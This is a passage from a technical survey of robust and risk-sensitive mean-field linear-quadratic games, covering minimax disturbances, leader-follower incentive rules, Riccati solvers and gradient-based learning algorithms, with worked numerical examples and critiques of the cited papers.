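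Two further estimates complete the proof. A deviation that does at least as well as $\hat u_i$ has bounded energy, since the objective penalizes the agent's effort even when $w=0$. The worst $w$ against such a deviation also has bounded energy, by the margin in the concavity condition. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives an upper bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ on the loss, so the true loss may be smaller.

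The cancellation depends on the form of $\hat u_i$, which, as Huang and Huang point out, is a plan based on the agent's own noise $W_i$ and functions computed in advance, not a feedback rule. If the agents reacted to their states instead, $w$ would change their average control as well as the mean, and the forecast would have to account for this. But such a plan is hard to carry out, because an agent that observes its state cannot tell how much of a movement came from $W_i$ and how much from the unknown $w$.

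### Agents that cooperate

In both models, each agent solves its own saddle-point problem, while the agents are in a Nash equilibrium with one another. Different agents may therefore guard against opposite disturbances. If half of the crowd starts at 1 and half at $-1$, the first half guards against an upward push and the second half against a downward one. Any real disturbance can be the worst case for at most one of the two halves.

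The whole game is zero-sum only if the agents share a cost. In *Social Optima in Robust Mean Field LQG Control*, Wang, Huang and Zhang (2019) have the agents minimise the sum of their costs under the worst common disturbance. They also allow the disturbance to react to the noise of all the agents, which Huang and Huang had considered too pessimistic. This does not change the condition on the penalty on the disturbance, because the disturbance still pushes all agents equally and the condition depends only on how the agents respond to that push when they start from zero. They derive decentralised rules that are asymptotically optimal, and show that the mean-square error in the forecast of the mean is of order $1/N$.

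The example shows what the agents gain by cooperating. The table uses $\Gamma=0.8$, $\gamma=0.7$, a horizon of 1 and a crowd that starts at 1. The last column gives the value of $\gamma$ below which the minimax problem breaks down.

| Model | Equation for $\Pi$, with $\kappa=1-\Gamma=0.2$ | Initial control | Initial worst disturbance | Critical $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents, no disturbance | $\kappa-\Pi^2$ | −0.188 | none | none |
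| Selfish agents, private disturbances, feedback rules | $\kappa-(1-1/\gamma^2)\Pi^2$ | −0.215 | 0.439 | 0.537 |
| Selfish agents, common disturbance | $\kappa-(1-\kappa/\gamma^2)\Pi^2$ | −0.192 | 0.079 | 0.127 |
| Cooperating agents, common disturbance | $\kappa^2-(1-1/\gamma^2)\Pi^2$ | −0.041 | 0.083 | 0.127 |

A selfish agent treats a private disturbance as far more dangerous than a common one, because it assumes that a private disturbance will drive it away from the crowd. A common disturbance moves the crowd too, so the agent guards against one only about a fifth as strong.

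With a common disturbance, the selfish agents push almost five times as hard as the cooperating ones. Each selfish agent tries to get below the crowd, but because they all do, the crowd moves down and most of the effort is wasted. Excluding private noise, which adds the same amount to both groups' costs, the worst-case cost per agent is 0.048 for the selfish agents and 0.041 for the cooperating ones, so selfish play remains inefficient even when agents guard against the worst case.

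### A leader, its followers and the critical price

In the third variant, the disturbance is an unknown drift that enters only the state of a leader with $N$ followers, such as a tax authority with its taxpayers. Xiang and Shi (2026) study this case in *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty*, where the followers' average state and control also affect the leader.

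The leader first solves a zero-sum game against the disturbance as if it could choose the followers' average control as well as its own. It then announces an incentive rule,

$$u_{0i}=\bar u_0^*+L\,(u_{1i}-\bar u_1^*),$$

where $u_{1i}$ is what follower $i$ does, $u_{0i}$ is how the leader treats that follower, and the starred terms are the leader's optimum. A follower who departs from the desired behaviour changes its own treatment in proportion. The leader chooses the matrix $L$ so that the followers' Nash equilibrium reproduces, on average, the behaviour the leader wants. So this model also contains a saddle point, between leader and disturbance, and a Nash equilibrium, among the followers.

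How low can the leader set the price? Let $K_\gamma$ measure the most that the disturbance could gain, per unit of squared state, if the leader did nothing. For the single agent at the start of this section, taken now as a leader without followers,

$$\frac{dK_\gamma}{ds}=1+\frac{K_\gamma^2}{\gamma^2},\qquad K_\gamma=\gamma\tan\frac s\gamma.$$

As $\gamma$ falls, $K_\gamma$ grows, until its escape time reaches the horizon at the critical value $\hat\gamma$, which here is $2T/\pi$, or 0.637 for $T=1$. At $\gamma=0.7$, the worst case is $4.89\,x_0^2$ for an idle leader and $1.597\,x_0^2$ under the optimal rule. At $\gamma=0.65$, these values rise to about $20.1\,x_0^2$ and $2.01\,x_0^2$.

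Xiang and Shi prove that for $\gamma>\hat\gamma$ the limiting game has exactly one saddle point, and state that for $\gamma\le\hat\gamma$ the upper value is unbounded for some starting state. In their proof, the disturbance is zero until a time when $K_{\hat\gamma}$ becomes infinite. It then acts on a leader with a nonzero state, and the gain exceeds any bound.

Two qualifications matter. The equation for $K_\gamma$ contains none of the leader's control coefficients, so a leader with ten times the power has the same $\hat\gamma$. The reason is that the leader commits to a control that may depend on the noise but not on the disturbance. A leader who reacts to the state can do better. In the example, the feedback rule keeps its guarantee for

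$$\gamma>\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\pi/2T)^2}},$$

which is 0.537 for $T=1$. On long horizons this threshold tends to 1, whereas $2T/\pi$ grows without limit. It is the same difference between plans and rules that produced two thresholds in the linear-quadratic game.

The other qualification is that the upper value can still be finite at $\gamma=\hat\gamma$, even though the worst case is unbounded for some of the leader's plans, such as staying idle after starting away from zero. In the example, the plan that the feedback rule would produce makes the disturbance's first-order gain zero, and the remaining terms are concave, so a saddle point exists at $\gamma=2/\pi$. Below $\hat\gamma$ the upper value cannot be finite, because the disturbance can achieve a second-order gain from every starting state.

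### Aversion to risk

The same equations can arise without an adversary, when an agent knows its model but dislikes risk and so minimises $\mathbb E\,e^{\theta L}$ instead of the expected cost $\mathbb E\,L$. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, and $\theta>0$ sets how much. *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games* (2012) introduced this criterion to the theory of large populations. Later work includes *Risk-sensitive linear-quadratic-Gaussian graphon mean-field games* (2026).

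A classical identity connects the two problems:

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E\,e^{\theta L}=\sup_v\,\mathbb E\Big[L-\frac1{2\theta}\int_0^Tv_t^2\,dt\Big].$$

On the right, $v$ adds a drift $\sigma v$ to the state. Adding this drift has the same effect as changing the probabilities of the noise paths, and the integral measures how far the new probabilities are from the true ones. A risk-averse agent therefore behaves as if an adversary could change these probabilities to hurt it, subject to a penalty with weight $1/\theta$ when $L$ carries the usual factor ½. The more risk-averse the agent, the smaller this penalty.

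The parameter $\theta$ again has a critical value. If $X$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and $L=X^2/2$, then $\mathbb E\,e^{\theta L}=(1-\theta\sigma^2)^{-1/2}$ for $\theta\sigma^2<1$. The expectation is infinite for $\theta\sigma^2\ge 1$, although the expected cost is only $\sigma^2/2$.

*On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* finds that the robust and risk-sensitive mean-field games have the same Riccati equation for $P$ when $c^2/s=\theta\sigma^2$. Their equilibria still differ, because agents in the robust game compute the mean as if the worst disturbances really happened. In the risk-sensitive game, the disturbance is only a way of weighing outcomes, so the mean depends only on the agents' controls.

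In the example with private disturbances, the risk-sensitive agents expect the mean to fall, while the robust agents expect it to rise. Each agent wants to be at 80% of the mean, so a falling mean requires more effort. Both use the same $P$, but the risk-sensitive agents start with a control of about −0.46, more than twice the robust agents' −0.215.

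## How are the strategies computed?

Any standard differential equation solver can compute the gains of a finite-horizon linear-quadratic game by integrating the Riccati equations backwards from the final time. On an infinite horizon, the constant gains solve algebraic equations, which are harder to handle for a game than for one decision maker. If the coefficients are unknown, the players have to find the gains by trial and error. Outside the linear-quadratic case, the computation has to work with the full distribution of the agents' states. The numbers below are illustrative calculations unless a paper is cited.

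### Solving the algebraic Riccati equations

For one decision maker, the usual iterative method is Newton's, which replaces the equation with its tangent at the current guess. The quadratic term has a single sign, so the equation curves the same way in every direction and lies on one side of its tangent. If the first guess is stabilising, the later guesses therefore approach the right solution from one side. In a game, the quadratic term can be positive in some directions and negative in others, so this argument fails.

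The starting guess matters even in one dimension. In the earlier mean game with agents that return to zero at rate $a=1.2$, Newton's method started at 1 converges to 1.309, the root that makes the mean grow, instead of the useful root 0.611.

Other solvers compute the stabilising solution from the eigenvectors of one large matrix. They can handle an indefinite quadratic term, but not shocks that depend on the state or the controls, because the equation then no longer has the form these solvers need. State-dependent shocks add the term $C^\top PC$, and control-dependent shocks put the unknown $P$ inside a matrix inverse.

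Wang replaces the game with a sequence of problems that have one decision maker each. In every round Player 2 keeps a fixed feedback rule, and Player 1 finds its best response by solving an ordinary Riccati equation. The solution then determines Player 2's rule for the next round. In the scalar game, with $r_1=B_1^2/R_1$ and $r_2=B_2^2/R_2$, Player 2's rule $v=(B_2/R_2)P_kx$ adds $r_2P_kx$ to the drift and subtracts $r_2P_k^2x^2$ from the running payoff. The next value $P_{k+1}$ is the stabilising solution $P$ of

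$$Q+2(A+r_2P_k)P-r_2P_k^2-r_1P^2=0.$$

The iteration starts from $P_0=0$, so in this example Player 2 does nothing in the first round. Each $P_{k+1}$ measures what Player 2 can guarantee with its current rule. This amount cannot exceed the value of the game, and it rises as the rule improves.

| Round | Deviation game | Mean game, $a=1.2$ | Mean game, $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.3620 | 0.414 |
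| 2 | 1.1514 | 0.5385 | 0.718 |
| 3 | 1.1547 | 0.6013 | 1.084 |
| 4 | 1.1547 | 0.6110 | 2.093 |
| 5 | 1.1547 | 0.6113 | 5.924 |
| Exact solution | 1.1547 | 0.6113 | none |

In the last column the game has no saddle point, and the numbers grow without limit.

Wang proves convergence under three conditions. Player 1's effort must have positive weight, both for individual corrections and for average orders. Player 1 must have a feedback rule that stabilises the state and limits what Player 2 can gain. Finally, once the products of states and controls have been eliminated, the running cost must be nonnegative and must depend on any part of the state that does not die out by itself.

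In the mean game, if Player 1 uses the feedback rule $\bar u=-\ell z$, Player 2's gain is bounded when $(a+\ell)^2>2.25\,(1+\ell^2)$. Player 1's best choice is $\ell=1/a$, which reduces the inequality to $a^2>1.25$. The feedback saddle point appears at the same threshold, $a\approx1.118$.

The theorem covers matrices, shocks that depend on the controls, and the one-way coupling between the two equations. Each round updates $P$, then uses the new $P$ to update $\Pi$. The theorem does not give the number of rounds needed, and each round still requires a solver for the one-player equations.

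From the second round on, the printed equation for the mean contains the whole matrix $P_{k+1}$ where it should contain only the increase $P_{k+1}-P_k$, which the lemma behind the proof uses. Implementing the printed version would generally give a limit that does not solve the game's equation.

Wang tests the method on one example with three-dimensional states and controls and two sources of noise. After three rounds, the remaining errors in the two equations are about $2\times10^{-9}$ and $2\times10^{-8}$, so the code presumably uses the correct formula. The example is favourable because the minimising player is about six times as strong as its opponent, measured by $r_1/r_2$ and judging by the diagonal entries of the matrices. The paper includes no case near the limit of solvability and no comparison with other solvers.

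### Adjusting the gains by their gradients

The players can also improve their gains step by step without solving a Riccati equation. Carmona, Hamidouche and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Optimization for Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Mean-Field Type Games*, do this for their discounted game over a population. Each player has one gain for deviations from the mean and one for the mean itself:

$$u=-K_1(x-\bar x)-L_1\bar x,\qquad v=K_2(x-\bar x)+L_2\bar x.$$

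The payoff is the sum of a function of $(K_1,K_2)$ and a function of $(L_1,L_2)$. In one dimension, let $a_K=A-B_1K_1+B_2K_2$ be the factor by which a deviation changes in one step. For fixed gains, the deviation part of the payoff is proportional to

$$P_K=\frac{Q+R_1K_1^2-R_2K_2^2}{1-\gamma a_K^2},$$

provided that $\gamma a_K^2<1$. If $\Sigma$ is the expected discounted sum of squared deviations, the derivatives of the payoff $C$ are

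$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial K_1}=2\Sigma\,\big(R_1K_1-\gamma B_1P_Ka_K\big),\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial K_2}=-2\Sigma\,\big(R_2K_2-\gamma B_2P_Ka_K\big).$$

Player 1 updates its gains by gradient descent and Player 2 by gradient ascent. The paper compares two update schedules. In the alternating schedule, each of 200 rounds has ten updates by Player 1 and one by Player 2. In the simultaneous schedule, both players update in each of 2,000 iterations. All gains start at zero and the step size is 0.1.

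The experiments use a one-dimensional game with $A=\bar A=0.4$, $B_1=\bar B_1=0.4$, $B_2=\bar B_2=0.3$, all cost weights equal to 0.4, and $\gamma=0.9$. Both schedules approach the equilibrium, but the alternating one takes more iterations because Player 2 updates its strategy less often. The paper shows the errors only as curves.

Solving the Riccati equations for these coefficients gives $K_1\approx0.155$, $K_2\approx0.116$, $L_1\approx0.680$ and $L_2\approx0.510$. Near the equilibrium, each simultaneous update reduces the error in $K_1$ and $K_2$ by about 4%, so no error is visible after 2,000 iterations. In the alternating schedule, each of Player 2's 200 updates reduces the error by about 3.6%, so less than a thousandth of it remains after all 200.

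This local calculation does not prove that the method converges from every starting point or in every game. Carmona and colleagues left a convergence proof to future work. They cite Zhang, Yang and Başar's earlier proof that three nested gradient methods converge in linear-quadratic zero-sum games without a population. Since the mean-field game splits into two such games, that result should apply to each if its assumptions hold. It would not directly cover an inner loop that stops after ten updates.

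### Estimating the gradient by simulation

If the coefficients are unknown, the players can estimate the gradient from simulated payoffs. To estimate Player 1's gradient, Carmona and colleagues add a random perturbation of length $\tau$ to each of its gains, simulate the game for 50 steps and multiply the resulting payoff by the perturbation. They average these products over 10,000 perturbations with $\tau=0.1$ and divide by $\tau^2$. Perturbations that raise the payoff get more weight than those that lower it, so the average points in a direction that increases the payoff. The simulator treats the population as infinite.

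Averaged over five runs, the gains again approach the equilibrium, though a single gradient estimate is very noisy. Its standard error is roughly the typical size of the payoff divided by $\tau$ and by the square root of the number of perturbations. Here that is about 0.1, while the true derivative with respect to $K_1$ at the starting point is $-0.067$. The method still works because the steps are small and the errors average out over many iterations. After convergence, $K_1$ should keep fluctuating by about 0.03 around 0.155.

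These fluctuations do little harm to Player 1 because, near a saddle point, the opponent's gain from an error grows only with the square of the error. If $K_1$ is off by 0.03, Player 2 can gain about 0.0002 by responding to it, in a game whose value is about 0.76.

### Working backwards in time

The nested and simultaneous methods can fail when the horizon is finite and each period has its own gains. *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zaman, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with $N$ cooperating agents who minimise a common cost while an adversary disturbs each agent separately. The agents look for a rule that keeps the cost below $\gamma^2$ times the energy of all the disturbances, including the random noise, where $\gamma$ is a level of protection, not a discount factor. In the limit of many agents, the problem is a zero-sum game between two controllers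 of one population.

The difficulty is that the payoff depends on products of gains from different periods. It need not be convex in Player 1's gains or concave in Player 2's, even if the game has a saddle point. Suppose the deviations follow $y_{t+1}=(1-K^1_t+K^2_t)\,y_t$, with weight 1 on the squared state and on Player 1's effort, and $\gamma^2=2$. If $M_{t+1}$ is the payoff per unit of squared state from time $t+1$ onwards, then the gains at time $t$ enter through

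$$(K_t^1)^2-2\,(K_t^2)^2+M_{t+1}\,(1-K_t^1+K_t^2)^2.$$

This is concave in $K_t^2$ only if $M_{t+1}\le 2$. At the saddle point, $M$ takes the values 1, 1.667, 1.909 and so on, counting back from the end, and never reaches 2. If all later gains are still zero, $M$ instead takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. A gradient method that updates all periods together therefore pushes Player 2's gain three periods before the end towards infinity, although the game has a saddle point.

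Zaman and colleagues avoid this by starting from the last period and working backward. In each period, an inner loop of simultaneous gradient steps finds the saddle point, given the gains already computed for later periods. If those later gains are accurate enough, every inner problem is strictly convex in Player 1's gain and strictly concave in Player 2's. The algorithm estimates gradients from simulated costs and keeps the gains within a fixed bound.

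The paper proves that, for small enough steps, the number of iterations in each inner loop grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the squared error in the gains. It also proves that errors from later periods do not grow too large as the algorithm works backward in time, if the error in each period is small enough. The theorem for the whole horizon bounds the error by order $\varepsilon$, but the theorem for one period gives that bound only for the squared error. It is therefore safer to assume that the final error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, with a constant that may depend on the horizon.

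The stated number of simulations also looks too small. The theorem uses perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ and about $1/\varepsilon$ simulations per gradient, so by the standard error rule above, the noise in the estimate grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Keeping the squared noise below $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ simulations with perturbations of that size, or about $1/\varepsilon^2$ with perturbations of size $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

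The main experiment uses three periods, two-dimensional states and controls, 1,000 simulated agents, 1,000 inner iterations and 50,000 perturbations per gradient. The error falls unevenly with simulated gradients and at a steady rate with exact ones. A second comparison uses exact gradients and horizons of two to five periods. The baseline, an exact version of the common multi-agent learning algorithm MADDPG, updates all periods at once. Its gains first diverge until they reach the imposed bound, then slowly return, taking longer as the horizon grows. The errors appear only as curves, as in the work of Carmona and colleagues.

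### What the limit guarantees for N robust agents

Zaman and colleagues also state that the limiting rule protects a finite population when the limiting game satisfies the protection condition with a margin of $CT/N$, where $T$ is the number of periods and $C$ is a constant. Their proof compares the costs in the finite and infinite populations for given gains on both sides. The constant in that comparison depends on the adversary's gains, so the proof does not bound the worst case over all disturbances.

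The exact solution for $N$ agents fills this gap. As in the continuous-time game, the limiting gains form a saddle point for every $N$, and they use only what Zaman and colleagues let each agent observe, its own state and the empirical mean. Let $M_t$ and $\bar M_t$ be the Riccati solutions for deviations and for the mean, and let $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma$ be the covariances of an agent's private starting state and private shocks. Then the required margin is exactly

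$$\frac1N\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big((\bar M_0-M_0)\Sigma_0\big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{tr}\big((\bar M_t-M_t)\Sigma\big)\Big].$$

It can be negative, in which case a finite population is easier to protect than an infinite one. The formula assumes that the adversary's average disturbance affects the mean once, as in the paper's Riccati equation. The paper's state equation adds this disturbance a second time, which would make the adversary four times as strong in the mean game.

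Since the gains are the same for every $N$, a learning algorithm that simulates a few agents has the same target as one that simulates a thousand. The size of the simulated population affects only the noise in the gradient estimates.

### Games without linear-quadratic structure

Outside the linear-quadratic case, two gains per player no longer describe the solution. For two teams with finitely many states, one can apply the recursion of Guan and colleagues on a grid of each team's possible distributions, working backwards from the final period. At each pair of grid points, one computes the maximin over the distributions that the teams can reach in one step. One computes the minimax separately, because it can differ from the maximin.

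Computing on a grid introduces error. In the earlier one-step game, Blue maximises $|\mu'-\nu'|$, the difference between the fractions of Blue and Red at node 2. The upper value is ½, which Red secures by splitting evenly. On a grid with spacing 0.2, Red cannot choose ½ and its best choices are 0.4 and 0.6, so the computed upper value is 0.6. If rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, the error at each step is at most proportional to the spacing, so a finer grid reduces it predictably.

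Computing the strategies becomes harder as the number of states grows, because a team's distribution over $n$ states, rounded to multiples of $1/G$, can take $\binom{G+n-1}{n-1}$ values. The table gives the number of grid points for two teams when $G=100$.

| States per agent | Grid points for one team | Pairs of grid points for two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 10,201 |
| 3 | 5,151 | about 26.5 million |
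| 5 | about 4.6 million | about 21 trillion |

These counts do not depend on the number of agents. A grid much finer than $1/\sqrt N$ helps little, because the theorem on finite teams already allows an error of that order. With 10,000 agents on each side, a grid spacing of 0.01 adds no more error than the finite teams do, up to a constant factor.

With more states, one has to approximate the value, usually with neural networks. MF-MAPPO, a 2025 algorithm for zero-sum games between two large teams, adapts proximal policy optimisation, a learning method that limits how far each update can change a strategy. Its networks use the teams' distributions instead of individual states, so they don't have to grow with the teams. But a payoff is generally not convex or concave in a network's parameters, so the convergence proof for linear gains does not apply, and the support for such methods comes from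 experiments.

A learned strategy therefore needs a separate test of its exploitability. In a linear-quadratic game, a Riccati equation gives the exploitability exactly, as it did for the rule with a precomputed mean. With neural networks, one can fix the strategy and train a new opponent against it. The opponent's gain is only a lower bound on the exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might gain more.
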